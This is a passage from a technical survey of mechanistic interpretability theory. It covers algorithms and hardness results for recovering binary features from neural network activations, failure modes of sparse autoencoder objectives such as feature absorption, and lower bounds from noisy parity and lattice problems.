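In the example with two features, the algorithm can choose (2,1) and (1,3). The assignments (1,0) and (0,1) give the two features. The assignment (1,1) gives a reading of 2 on (3,4), which is not binary, so the algorithm discards it. The assignment (0,0) gives a reading that is always zero.

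The running time is on the order of nd2ᵈ + nmd + md², where n is the number of activations, m is the number of dimensions, and d is the number of features. It grows linearly with n and m but exponentially with d. For 20 features and 10,000 activations, the first term is about 2 × 10¹¹ steps, which a computer can do in minutes. For 80 features, there are about 10²⁴ possible assignments of binary values to the features.

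Most assignments fail early, so checking one activation at a time saves work. The Littlewood–Offord lemma, a classical result in combinatorics, limits how many assignments can pass each check. If the new activation is a weighted sum of all d chosen ones, with nonzero weights, then at most a fraction of order 1/√d of the assignments give it a value of 0 or 1. With 25 features, a single check leaves at most 31% of the assignments, though the lemma doesn't reduce the running time to a polynomial. Slawski and colleagues also passed the search to a commercial integer-programming solver, which uses similar eliminations, and report that this made even 80 features manageable on random test problems.

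They also studied how often extra solutions occur. Suppose each feature is on independently in half of the inputs, and consider only combinations of features whose weights add up to one. If n exceeds d by at least some constant, the probability that such a combination is two-valued without being a single feature is at most about

4 · C(d,3) · (3/4)ⁿ

where C(d,3) is the number of ways to choose three features. For 10 features and 100 activations this is roughly 10⁻¹⁰. Experiments by Slawski and colleagues suggest that the result also holds for other frequencies, as long as they stay well away from 0 and 1. The features that interpretability researchers look for are usually much rarer than that.

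The algorithm assumes that the data have an exact solution, so it doesn't contradict the theorem that fitting one on/off feature and an offset is NP-hard.

For noisy data, Slawski and colleagues first project the activations onto the d dimensions in which they vary most. They then round every candidate's readings to 0 or 1 and keep the d candidates that rounding changes least. In a test with 10 features, 20 dimensions and 1,000 data points, this recovered the codes almost as well as a method given the true dictionary, as long as the noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.06. A standard alternating method that let the codes take any value from 0 to 1 sometimes failed to recover the true codes even without noise.

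They also applied the method to DNA methylation, a chemical marking that is either present or absent at each site in a given cell type. A blood sample mixes several cell types, so its measured methylation at a site is a weighted sum of on/off values. In the terms of the linear feature model, sites are inputs, blood samples are dimensions and cell types are features. From 500 sites and 12 samples, the method recovered profiles of four cell types that matched 96% of the entries in the profiles that best fit the data given the known cell-type proportions. The method therefore worked on real data, but with three times as many dimensions as features.

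### Replacing patterns with averages

Slawski and colleagues build their candidates from small parts of the data, so collecting more activations does little to reduce the effect of noise. Jaffe and colleagues compute candidates from averages over the whole sample instead. Their method relies on the fact that 0 and 1 are the only numbers equal to their own squares. If y = v · x is always 0 or 1, then y² = y, and therefore

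E[y²x] = E[yx]

where E is the average over all inputs. These are m quadratic equations for v. Their coefficients are the averages of products of two or three coordinates, which one can estimate more and more accurately as the sample grows.

Every two-valued reading solves the equations, but so do some others. In the example with directions (2,1) and (1,3), suppose all four activations are equally common. The nonzero solutions are the two correct vectors and v = (6/25, 3/25), whose readings are 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2. These readings satisfy the equations on average, although three of them are neither 0 nor 1. A second stage therefore has to compute each candidate's readings on actual activations and reject v.

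To solve the equations, Jaffe and colleagues first change coordinates so that the averages of products of two coordinates form a d × d identity matrix. The averages of products of three coordinates become a d × d × d array T, and the equations take the form

T(u, u) = λu, with u of length one

where T(u, u) is the vector that results from multiplying T by u along two of its three sides. This is the tensor version of the eigenvector problem for matrices. A feature that is on in a fraction p of inputs appears as a solution with λ = 1/√p. A matrix of this size has at most d eigenvectors in general position, but a tensor can have up to 2ᵈ − 1, and finding all of them is computationally hard in general.

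Besides rigidity, the method requires that for every feature i the matrix

2E[zᵢ zzᵀ] − E[zzᵀ]

has full rank. This matrix is the derivative of the equations at the solution for feature i. Full rank means that the solution is isolated and that small errors in the averages move it only slightly. Independent features that are each on less than half the time satisfy this condition. Three or more independent features that are on exactly half the time violate it, although random codes of that kind are usually rigid.

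Gaussian noise adds terms to the averages that depend only on the noise level and the mean activation, so the algorithm can subtract them. Noise also spreads out the readings, which for a correct vector v should follow two bell curves centred on 0 and 1, with relative sizes that depend on λ. The algorithm compares the distribution of each candidate's readings with this prediction and keeps the d candidates that fit best. Jaffe and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated dictionary shrinks in proportion to 1/√n at any fixed noise level.

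On simulated data with 6 features in 30 dimensions, the tensor method's error fell at the predicted rate, while the error of Slawski and colleagues' method did not fall to zero as the sample grew. The two methods were comparable at low noise, but the tensor method was far more accurate at high noise. Another test used simulated genomes of 50 people descended from three long-separated populations. The on/off assumption holds only roughly for these data, because a genetic variant can be common in a population without being universal. A modified version of the algorithm estimated each person's ancestry better than two specialised programs in two of three settings, and about as well as the better program in the third.

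The running time is again exponential in d. Jaffe and colleagues learned 12 features in less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer. If the time doubles with each extra feature, 40 features could take up to 5,000 years. They give no proven bound for the step that solves the tensor equations, though that step is easy to spread over many machines.

The exponential search is unnecessary when the features are independent or when exactly one is on at a time. The second case is the Gaussian mixture with linearly independent centres. In both cases, the array T (after subtracting the means, if the features are independent) splits into d perpendicular parts, which a simple iteration finds in polynomial time. Mutually exclusive features are not rigid, but the true features are the only solutions with a particular kind of stability, so the iteration can distinguish them from their unions. The exponential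 running time therefore comes from allowing arbitrary correlations between features.

### A polynomial-time algorithm

Kueng and Tropp (2019), in *Binary Component Decomposition Part II*, showed that recovering correlated features need not take exponential time. They replace the values 0 and 1 with −1 and 1, which only adds a constant vector to every activation. Let s be the vector of one feature's n values across the sample. Every diagonal entry of the n × n matrix ssᵀ is then 1. The combinatorial constraint that each entry of s is −1 or 1 therefore gives a linear constraint on the matrix, which makes convex optimisation possible.

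1. Compute the space of all possible readings, meaning all lists (v · x₁, …, v · xₙ).
2. Solve a *semidefinite program*, a convex problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. The program looks for a matrix with ones on the diagonal that comes from this space and is compatible with the activations. Its solution is a weighted average of the matrices ssᵀ of the true features.
3. Maximise a random linear function of the matrix entries over all matrices of this kind. They form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, with one corner for each feature. The maximum lies at a corner, which reveals one feature.
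4. Remove that feature from the weighted average and repeat until none is left. Then solve linear equations for the dictionary.

*Binary Component Decomposition Part I* (Kueng and Tropp, 2021) treats matrices that are already weighted sums of this kind. The dot products between activations form such a matrix if the features take the values −1 and 1 and their directions are perpendicular. The semidefinite program in step 2 extends the method to directions that are linearly independent but not perpendicular.

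The codes must satisfy a condition called *Schur independence*. For on/off features, the following lists of n numbers have to be linearly independent: a list of ones, the values of each feature, and the product of the values of each pair of features. To see why this rules out spurious readings, write a reading as y = u₁z₁ + … + u_dz_d. The equation y² = y then becomes

Σᵢ uᵢ(uᵢ − 1)zᵢ + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ uᵢuⱼzᵢzⱼ = 0

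on every input. Linear independence forces every coefficient to be zero. Each uᵢ is therefore 0 or 1, and no two of them can both be 1, so y is a single feature or always zero. Schur independence implies rigidity, and it is easy to check for a given set of codes.

But this condition is somewhat stronger. In the two-feature example, it requires all four activations, whereas the two-valued readings would be unique even without (0,0). It fails if two features never occur together, because their product is then always zero. It also fails if exactly k features are active on every input, because their values then always add up to k.

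There are 1 + d(d + 1)/2 lists, so at least that many activations are necessary. For 1,000 features, that is 500,501. *Linear Independence of Random Boolean Tensor Powers at the Dimension Threshold* (Luh, 2026) proves that when features are independent and on half the time, this minimum is enough with probability approaching one as the number of features grows. Earlier results needed a sample larger by an unspecified constant factor. Rarer features need more data, because every pair still has to occur together.

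The algorithm runs in polynomial time but is still impractical at this scale. With 1,000 features, the matrix in the semidefinite program would have about 250 billion entries. One could rewrite the program with a matrix of roughly 1,000 by 1,000, but it would still have half a million constraints, and the algorithm has to solve such a program for each feature.

Noise is the more serious weakness. Kueng and Tropp can handle gross errors, in which a fraction of the entries are arbitrarily wrong or some coordinates contain only noise. If the feature directions are random and there are enough dimensions, convex methods remove these errors completely before the factorisation. Small Gaussian noise in every entry is harder to handle because no preprocessing step removes it exactly, and Kueng and Tropp leave that case to future work. Real activations are unlikely to follow x = Wz without such noise.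 Finding a single binary vector hidden in an otherwise random space of readings is a different problem, with separate evidence about its hardness.

### More features than dimensions

All three algorithms require linearly independent feature directions, so d can be at most m, which excludes superposition. Without this restriction, two-valued readings can disappear. To read only feature 1, v must be perpendicular to all the other directions. Suppose we add a third feature with direction (1,−1) to the example with directions (2,1) and (1,3). Any two of these directions span the plane, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and no feature has a two-valued reading any more. In general, at most m features can have such readings, and if there are more than m features with random directions, none does.

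An activation may determine the code even when a linear reading can't extract it. Suppose a layer has one dimension and four features with directions 1, 2, 4 and 8. Because each feature is either on or off, every whole-number activation from 0 to 15 corresponds to exactly one code. But for any nonzero v, the reading v · x takes 16 different values across these codes, so it can't equal the value of a single feature, which takes only two.

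When features are sparse, a nearly two-valued reading does not necessarily correspond to a single feature. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, 65,536 random feature directions and five active features, the reading along a feature's own direction is typically within about 0.03 of 0 or 1. The reading along the sum of two feature directions is also nearly two-valued, except when both features are active. Any given pair is active together in only about one input in 200 million, so a sample of a million activations contains almost no evidence against treating "either feature is active" as a single feature. An algorithm could reject such unions by preferring readings that are on less often, but it would then rely on sparsity again.

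Luh's theorem doesn't help with superposition either, because it reduces the number of activations that Kueng and Tropp's algorithms need but still requires linearly independent directions. Binary autoencoders, which restrict hidden units to 0 or 1, can have more units than dimensions, but none of these guarantees applies to them.

The algorithms may be more useful for narrow datasets. If a researcher chooses inputs on which only a dozen features vary and the rest of the activation stays constant, the directions of those features could well be linearly independent, even if the layer represents many thousands of features. The constant part would act as an offset. Kueng and Tropp's version for values of −1 and 1 can handle this offset if it is linearly independent of the feature directions, and would then recover each feature without determining which value means "on". In natural text or photographs,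 far more features vary at once, and a researcher can't hold all but a few of them constant.

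## The argument that the objective fails before the computation does

The third position holds that even a perfect optimiser would return the wrong features. Its simplest example needs only two of them.

### A hierarchy with no search problem

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and two on/off features. Feature A has direction (1,0), feature B has direction (0,1), and B is on only when A is, just as a "dog" feature would be on only when an "animal" feature is. The activation is (1,0) when only A is on and (1,1) when both are on. There is no noise or superposition, and the directions are orthogonal.

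The true dictionary represents (1,1) with both features at strength 1, so the penalty ‖z‖₁ is 2. Replacing B's direction with (0.71, 0.71), the unit vector midway between the two original directions, gives a merged dictionary that represents the same activation with a single unit at strength 1.41. Both dictionaries have two directions, reconstruct everything exactly, and have a penalty of 1 on (1,0), but the merged dictionary's penalty on (1,1) is 0.59 lower.

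No dictionary that reproduces the data can have a lower penalty than the merged one. If all directions have length one, the triangle inequality gives ‖x‖ ≤ ‖z‖₁ for any code z that reproduces x, with equality only if all the active directions point the same way. The penalty is therefore at least 1 on (1,0) and at least 1.41 on (1,1), and the merged dictionary reaches both limits. It is still the optimum if the loss allows some reconstruction error, unless λ is so large that every code is zero.

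A one-layer encoder can compute the merged codes with the units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(1.41x₂). A researcher who sees the first unit fire on cats, horses and parrots will probably label it "animal", but it does not fire on dogs. Interpretability researchers call this *feature absorption*, because the unit for the specific feature has absorbed the general feature on inputs where both are present.

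The problem persists when features vary in strength. If A has strength 1 and B has strength ½, the penalty is 1.5 for the true code and 1.21 for the merged dictionary. The problem can also persist when A and B are independent. B then also occurs without A, so an SAE with two units must use the true directions to reconstruct everything. But if the SAE has a third unit, using it for "A and B" gives the lowest penalty. Chen and colleagues' recovery theorem excludes such cases by assuming that features seldom occur together.

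Maximum likelihood has the same problem if the model treats features as independent. Suppose A is on in 10% of inputs, and B is on in half of those inputs and no others. With the true directions, the model predicts B without A in 4.5% of inputs, which never happens. With the merged directions, the two features become "A without B" and "A with B", each on in 5% of inputs, and the model's only error is predicting both at once in 0.25% of inputs. If there is little noise, the merged dictionary fits better by about 0.18 bits per activation, so more data makes the wrong answer look more certain. A model that allowed any dependence between features would give both dictionaries the same likelihood.

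### What reconstruction error leaves open

Removing the sparsity penalty that causes the merging would leave only reconstruction error, which constrains the features even less. An SAE with 2m hidden units can reconstruct every activation by copying the neurons. For each coordinate xᵢ, one unit computes ReLU(xᵢ), another computes ReLU(−xᵢ), and the decoder subtracts the second from the first. In a layer with 1,536 dimensions this takes 3,072 units, far fewer than researchers normally use, and the loss is zero even though the SAE has found no features.

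Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a revised version of their paper on spurious minima, give a more general result of this kind. When features are so sparse that they practically always occur alone, an SAE has zero loss if and only if

wⱼ = Ŵσ(Ewⱼ) for every feature j

where σ is the activation function, such as ReLU. With more hidden units than features, many choices of E and Ŵ satisfy these equations. Tang and colleagues show a case with four features in which the loss is almost zero and none of the learned directions matches a true one. This is a failure at the global optimum, so better search would not help. A limit on the number of active units rules out copying the neurons, because that solution keeps about half of the units active on every input. The choice between solutions then depends on sparsity,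 which is what favours merging in the hierarchy example.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, also study global optima of the reconstruction loss. They assume independent features, no noise, and an SAE whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. If the feature directions form opposite pairs or polygons, they claim, setting the encoder matrix to the transpose of W minimises the loss. The estimated code is then

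ẑ = ReLU(WᵀWz)

In the first example from Cui and colleagues, three features have directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1) and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the estimated code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature, which was the strongest, has shrunk to a fifth of its strength, and the third has disappeared. They call these effects *feature shrinking* and *feature vanishing*. But the estimated code and the true strengths produce exactly the same activation, so no method can recover the true strengths from that activation, whatever objective it uses.

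Their second example uses three directions 120 degrees apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), which doesn't reproduce the activation. The code (0.4, 0.2, 0) does, and basis pursuit would find it. So the SAE misses the second feature because of its one-layer encoder, but any method that looks for the sparsest code would miss the third.

The claim about polygons also seems too broad. An SAE with a fourth hidden unit could copy the two coordinates and reach zero loss, whereas the three true directions leave an error whenever features overlap as in this example. The claim holds for opposite pairs, because there the true directions also give zero loss.

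Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit where each feature is almost always off, so that practically no input has two active features. They also require that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can satisfy this, so the theorem covers at most twofold superposition. In their simulations with 200 features in 20 dimensions, each SAE unit responded to fewer features as the features became sparser. This fits the theory but doesn't show full recovery.

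Their remedy starts from the difference between the loss an SAE minimises and the one a researcher cares about. If r = z − ẑ is the error in the code and the decoder is correct, then

reconstruction error = ‖Wr‖², code error = ‖r‖²

In the first example, r is (0, 0.8, 0.8). The code error is 1.28, but the reconstruction error is zero because the last two directions cancel. Cui and colleagues propose weighting each activation coordinate in the loss, with smaller weights for coordinates that mix more features. They use a coordinate's variance as a stand-in for how few features it mixes. In simulations, the weighting lowered the code error when features were not very sparse. On the language model Pythia-160M, it raised an automated interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average over 12 layers, though an easily interpreted unit need not match a true feature. No choice of weights changes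 the reconstruction error in the first example, because Wr is zero in every coordinate.

### Local minima

Tang and colleagues also have results on search, in which they approximate the SAE loss by adding up the error on each feature as if it occurred alone. If there are d features and each is on in a fraction p of inputs, the approximation is off by at most (dp)²C, where C is the largest squared error on any input. This bound is informative only when dp, the average number of features active per input, is below one.

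The approximate loss is *piecewise biconvex*. Once we fix which hidden units respond to which features, the loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is held fixed, and vice versa. A training method can therefore reach a *partial minimum*, where changing the encoder or decoder alone cannot reduce the loss within that pattern of responses. The spurious minimum described earlier, where one unit responds to both features and the other never fires, is a partial minimum. If the features are equally important and have directions (1,0) and (0,1), its loss is 1, although giving each feature its own unit would reduce the loss to zero.

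Tang and colleagues overgeneralize when they state that such a minimum exists for every pattern an encoder can produce in which each feature activates exactly one unit and some unit responds to several features. Suppose one unit responds to features 1 and 2, another unit is dead, and feature 1 counts twice as much in the loss because it is twice as common. Each round of improving the decoder and then the encoder doubles the first unit's response to feature 1 relative to feature 2. That unit ends up representing only feature 1, so there is no partial minimum at which it responds to both. The result is still bad because the other unit stays dead and nothing represents feature 2.

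These are search failures, and a better algorithm could avoid them. On the language model Llama 3.1 8B, Tang and colleagues found that restarting dead units during training gave a lower final loss than standard training. Standard training had therefore not reached the optimum, but this result does not show that the lower loss came with better features.

The paper also explains feature absorption as a search failure. In its example, an SAE should have one unit for all dogs, but one unit responds to three breeds and another responds to border collies. The paper proves that an encoder that can produce the intended pattern can also produce one with a breed split off, and infers that training can get stuck there. But one decoder direction can't match four different breeds, so giving border collies their own unit lowers the reconstruction error. Better optimisation should reduce absorption if it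 is a search failure, but would make it occur more reliably in the hierarchy example, where absorption is the optimum.

Bad features in a trained SAE could come from a poor objective or a poor optimum, and experiments often don't separate the two. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that SAEs fall short of dictionaries learned with supervision. When two concepts mattered for a task, an SAE tended to learn only the stronger one, even if the difference was slight. SAEs also tended to split binary concepts into features without a clear interpretation. Both problems also appeared in simple toy models, but in trained SAEs they could still have either cause.

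As a remedy, Tang and colleagues propose *feature anchoring*, a penalty that pulls some encoder rows and the matching decoder columns towards known feature directions. In the hierarchy example, anchoring A would work well because a unit with encoder row (1,0) fires whenever A is on, which leaves exactly B's direction for the other unit to reconstruct. Anchoring only the decoder would achieve nothing, because the merged dictionary already contains A's direction. On synthetic data, anchoring some of the true features raised the share of the remaining features recovered by a TopK SAE from 84.9% to 87.6%.

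For real data, Tang and colleagues use the average activation of a labelled class as the anchor. If half of all animals in the data are dogs, the average for "animal" is (1, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.89 with A's direction. The anchors can therefore contain the correlations that anchoring is supposed to remove.

### Extracting concepts as latent variables

The general question is which assumptions would make the true features the only answer. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concepts as hidden random variables that generate the activations. In their framework, a model consists of a distribution over concepts and a rule, possibly random, that turns concepts into activations. They assume the researcher knows the exact distribution of the activations, so neither sample size nor computing power is a limit.

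Two models can still produce the same distribution of activations but imply different probabilities for the concepts behind them. Suppose an activation has only two values, u and v, which are equally common. In one model, each value corresponds to its own concept. In another, concept *a* occurs three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while concept *b* always produces v. This also makes u and v equally common. But once v is observed, the concept is certain under the first model, while *a* and *b* each have probability one half under the second.

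Squires and Ravikumar's main theorem applies when the candidate rules share the same source of randomness. It reduces identifiability to finding which changes of concepts keep both the concept distribution and the rule within the classes the researcher allows. If only harmless changes such as renumbering do so, the concepts are identifiable.

In the hierarchy example, assuming binary features and a linear dictionary is not enough to identify the features, because "A without B" can replace A. Requiring orthogonal directions would rule out this substitution, since the directions for "A without B" and "A with B" have a cosine similarity of 0.71. But the requirement helps only if the network uses orthogonal directions for A and B, which we can't determine from the activations.

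### Features of the activations and features of the model

More broadly, some interpretability researchers distinguish *features of the activations*, which give a short description of the activations' statistics, from *features of the model*, which are the variables the network uses in its computations. They object that methods that examine one layer at a time are designed to find the first kind and may miss the second.

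Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary of four directions can have one for each colour and each shape, with two active on each picture, or one for each combination, with only one active. If the colour and shape directions are orthogonal and have length one, the L1 penalty on each picture is 2 for the first dictionary and 1.41 for the second, so an SAE trained to its optimum learns the combinations.

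A second network could be identical up to this layer but have later layers that use each combination for a different purpose. The combinations would then be the right features for that network. Both networks have the same activations at this layer, so no algorithm that uses only those activations can identify the right features for both, whatever its objective or running time. The hierarchy example is weaker, because a different objective could in principle have ranked its dictionaries correctly.

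Activations can also contain structure that the network never uses. If a network receives pairs of numbers that lie on a complicated curve but processes the two numbers separately, an SAE may divide the curve into segments that play no role in the network's computation. Unused structure also arises as a by-product of computation. A layer might use ten neurons to approximate x², while the next layer uses only the one direction in those ten dimensions that carries the result. A method that analyses the activations of the ten neurons has no basis for singling out that direction.

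One example questions whether a dictionary is the right kind of answer at all. Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of a layer, spanned by 50 attributes such as size and furriness. The direction for "elephant" is a weighted sum of attribute directions. Some later computations read the animal, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others read attributes, for instance to infer that a furry animal may trouble people with allergies. We can then write the same activation in two ways:

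x = (sum over 1,000 animals) = (sum over 50 attributes)

If a dictionary contained all 1,050 directions (1,000 animals and 50 attributes), each at the strength that the network reads, their sum would be 2x, twice the activation. Halving every strength fixes the reconstruction, but then no entry of the code equals the number that the network uses. If the dictionary contains only the animals, a computation that reads size appears to depend on 1,000 features, and if it contains only the attributes, one that reads "elephant" appears to depend on 50. The network can use all 1,050 features, and a linear reading can recover each of them approximately, but they don't add up to the activation as x = Wz requires.

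Critics of the example reply that such a network has no concept of an elephant apart from its 50 attributes, so the attributes are the real features. Defenders answer that the elephant direction is still special because particular computations use it, and that describing the network by attributes hides those computations. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a feature, which Elhage and colleagues also left unsettled. It is also unclear how often real networks behave this way, since these examples are thought experiments.

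### Better objectives, more assumptions and weaker targets

A penalty on the overlap between directions would reverse the ranking in the hierarchy example, because the true directions are orthogonal and the merged ones are not. If the network instead gave dogs a direction that overlaps with "animal", the same penalty could favour a wrong dictionary. Mencattini and colleagues propose adding a better prior, which carries a similar risk because the prior has to match how the features occur together. An objective can also include gradients or weights, which contain information about what later layers read.

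Someone who only wants to know what a network represents may not need the exact features. If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle", a person can still see that the network represents red, and can add up the effects of both units. But a layer's neurons also contain all the information in the activation, and nobody considers a list of neuron values an explanation. Merged features are far more readable than neurons, but their usefulness depends on how many units someone has to combine to recover a familiar concept.

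Changing a feature inside the network and observing the output gives some evidence about whether the network uses it. This test is less useful for choosing between similar directions. In the hierarchy example, adding the merged direction to an activation strengthens both A and B, and the output may seem to fit either label.

A more modest aim is to recover a subspace without determining its axes. The true and merged dictionaries in the hierarchy example span the same plane, and any two bases for the 50 dimensions that represent the animals span the same subspace. Knowing the subspace is enough to delete everything the network represents there, or to detect when any of it becomes active. Labelled examples can then identify individual features, but only for concepts that someone has labelled.

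A method still has to find the subspaces. If "dog" and "animal" share a subspace because they occur together, the method needs a rule for how much co-occurrence is enough, and in natural text almost every feature is correlated with some others. Under superposition, the subspaces may also have more dimensions in total than the layer does. They then overlap, and separating them is another sparse recovery problem, with groups of features instead of single features.

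## Whether hardness survives on random data

Some models are probably hard to learn even from data they generate. In the best-understood cases, either the hidden structure leaves all simple averages of the data unchanged, or there are too few activations for the number of features. The NP-hardness theorems use points constructed to encode a covering problem, which interpretability researchers never have to fit, so the theorems would hardly matter to them if fast algorithms could always recover a dictionary from activations it generated.

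### What counts as evidence

Suppose any two people in a population of a million know each other with probability one half, and someone adds a hidden group in which everybody knows everybody. Exhaustive search can find the group if it has more than about 40 members, but all known fast algorithms need about 1,000. Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, note that current techniques seem unable to derive such gaps between exhaustive search and fast algorithms from P ≠ NP. Researchers therefore rely on other evidence of hardness.

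One kind is a reduction from cryptography. It turns random instances of a problem that encryption relies on into random instances of the learning problem, so a fast learning algorithm would break the encryption. If the encryption is secure, this rules out every fast algorithm, including ones not yet invented.

The alternative is to prove that a whole class of algorithms fails. Such a proof needs no conjecture, but it leaves open whether an algorithm outside the class would succeed. *Statistical-query* algorithms use averages of chosen functions over the whole distribution, each given with a small error, rather than individual data points. *Low-degree polynomial* algorithms compute a polynomial in the entries of the data whose degree is roughly the logarithm of the input size. They include most methods that use the leading eigenvector of a matrix. *Sum-of-squares* algorithms solve convex problems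 of the kind that Barak, Kelner and Steurer used for dictionary learning. According to Zadik and colleagues, the best fast algorithms known for a surprisingly wide range of statistical problems belong to such classes. If a class fails on a new problem, that is therefore a reason to suspect that the problem is hard.

### Learning parity with noise

In the parity problem, each example has, say, 1,000 random bits and a label. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret set of positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the secret set. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination finds the set from slightly more than 1,000 examples. Yet all three classes of algorithms fail on this problem, because none of them includes Gaussian elimination.

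Now suppose each label is wrong with probability 10%. A few thousand examples still determine the secret set in principle, because the correct set agrees with about 90% of the labels and any other set with about half. But elimination needs 1,000 correct equations, and the chance that 1,000 random examples are all labeled correctly is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The *noisy parity assumption* is that, for some error rate below one half, no fast algorithm can learn the parity.

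Under this assumption, some *hidden Markov models* are hard to learn. These models have a hidden state that changes at random from step to step, and each state produces an observation. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) defines one that produces random bits and then their noisy parity. Its hidden state needs only four values, because it records only the current bit and the parity of the secret bits so far. Anyone who learned to compute the probabilities of these sequences could predict the final bit, and so would have learned the parity. Kearns and colleagues used noisy parity in the same way for probabilistic automata in 1994, and Mossel and Roch point out in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* that the same construction works for hidden Markov models with four states.

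A discrete latent-variable model can be hard to learn even when it is small and generated all the data. If we leave out the label, or any one of the secret bits, the remaining observations are independent fair coin flips. Averages that involve only a few coordinates therefore contain no information about the secret set.

Mossel and Roch also give a fast algorithm for hidden Markov models whose transition matrices have determinants that are not too close to zero. The parity model violates this condition. Its next state depends on the parity so far but not on the current bit, so the transition matrix has identical rows and a determinant of zero.

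This result doesn't directly apply to the linear feature model, which adds up feature directions and doesn't compute parities, but it could apply to the distribution of the codes. If one feature were the noisy parity of a secret group of 1,000 others, learning the full distribution of the codes would mean solving the parity problem, even with a known dictionary. Learning only the dictionary wouldn't require finding that relationship.

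### Lower bounds for Gaussian mixtures

A similar construction works for continuous data. It uses a mixture of flat clouds stacked like pancakes along a hidden direction u, with Gaussian noise in all directions perpendicular to u. With ten clouds, the positions and weights can be chosen so that the first 19 moments along u match those of a Gaussian. The first difference then appears in the 20th moments, and in 1,000 dimensions there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ of these. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart introduced such "Gaussian pancakes" in 2017 and, as Zadik and colleagues report, proved that they are hard for statistical-query algorithms.

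Reductions from lattice problems give evidence of hardness that applies to all algorithms. A 2021 reduction by Bruna and colleagues shows that a fast algorithm for noisy pancakes would give a fast quantum algorithm for certain worst-case lattice problems. Cryptographers believe no such quantum algorithm exists. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) starts instead from *learning with errors* (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations modulo a number when each equation contains a small error. Many encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers rely on this problem being hard. The paper's reduction strengthens the hardness results for estimating the density of a Gaussian mixture.

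Pancakes are flat, whereas the clouds in the linear feature model are round. Liu and Li's algorithm clusters round clouds even when they are quite close together. The remaining evidence of hardness concerns small samples. *Computational lower bounds in latent models* (2025) proves low-degree lower bounds for K round clusters in m dimensions. Apart from logarithmic factors, clustering seems hard when the squared distance between the centres, in units of the noise variance, is below

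min( √m, √(mK²/n) )

For 1,000 mutually exclusive features in 4,096 dimensions and a million activations, this threshold is 64, which corresponds to a distance of 8 standard deviations. With four billion activations, it drops to about 1 and only the logarithmic terms remain, so collecting more data removes most of the barrier.

### One binary feature in Gaussian noise

The pancake model with two infinitely thin clouds is the closest match to the problem of finding a single binary feature. Its activations are

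xᵢ = sᵢu + noise perpendicular to u

where sᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, u has length one, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to u. As in Kueng and Tropp's setting, the reading u · xᵢ is always 1 or −1, but here Gaussian noise takes the place of all the other features. Researchers also describe this as finding a planted ±1 vector in a random subspace, because the lists of readings (v · x₁, …, v · xₙ) for all possible v form a subspace that is random except that it contains the vector of signs.

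Along u, the first three moments are the same as for a Gaussian, but the fourth is 1 instead of 3. Mao and Wein (2021), in *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace*, analyse a spectral method that exploits this difference. In slightly simplified form, it computes the matrix

A = (1/n) Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ‖² − (m − 1) ) xᵢxᵢᵀ − 3I

where I is the identity matrix. With unlimited data, A has eigenvalue −2 in the direction u and 0 in every perpendicular direction, so its leading eigenvector is u. With a finite sample, random errors drown out this eigenvalue unless n is well above m². Rare signals need less data. If s is nonzero on only a fraction ρ of inputs, and then equally often positive and negative, the method needs n to be well above ρ²m² and also well above m. (It fails at ρ = 1/3, where the fourth moment is the same as for a Gaussian.)

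Zadik and colleagues found a method that needs only m + 1 activations when the readings are exact. In two dimensions, for example, it needs three activations, such as (−0.2, 1.4), (1, 0.5) and (−2.2, 0.4).

1. Any three vectors in two dimensions are linearly dependent. In this case, x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃ = 0.
2. Take the dot product of this equation with u. The result is s₁ − 2s₂ − s₃ = 0, in which only the signs are unknown.
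3. Find the signs that solve this equation. They are (1, 1, −1), or the same signs reversed.
4. Solve the linear equations u · xᵢ = sᵢ, which gives u = (0.6, 0.8).

The third step is a subset-sum problem. Subset sum is NP-hard in general, but it is easy for random numbers with enough digits. It can then be solved with the *LLL algorithm* of Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, which finds short vectors in a *lattice*, the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. LLL may return a vector that is exponentially longer than the shortest one. Zadik and colleagues therefore construct a lattice in which the vector of signs is short and every vector that isn't a multiple of it is so long that LLL returns a multiple, which reveals the signs.

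The table compares the sample sizes, leaving out logarithmic factors in the last three rows.

| Result | Number of activations | For m = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| No method can recover u exactly | up to m − 1 | up to 4,095 |
| Lattice reduction works without noise | m + 1 | 4,097 |
| Sum-of-squares bounds suggest hardness | below m^1.5 | below 260,000 |
| Low-degree bounds suggest hardness | below m² | below 17 million |
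| The spectral method works | above m² | above 17 million |

A small amount of noise in the readings defeats the lattice method. If the readings differ slightly from 1 and −1, the correct signs no longer solve the equation in the third step exactly, and many wrong patterns come just as close. With 101 activations and errors of about 0.001, there are around 10²⁷ such patterns. Rounding has the same effect. The proof uses more than 10¹⁶ bits for each number when m is 4,096, whereas networks often store activations with 16 bits per entry. Diakonikolas and Kane independently published a similar algorithm in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021). With 2m activations, it tolerates only noise that is exponentially small in m.

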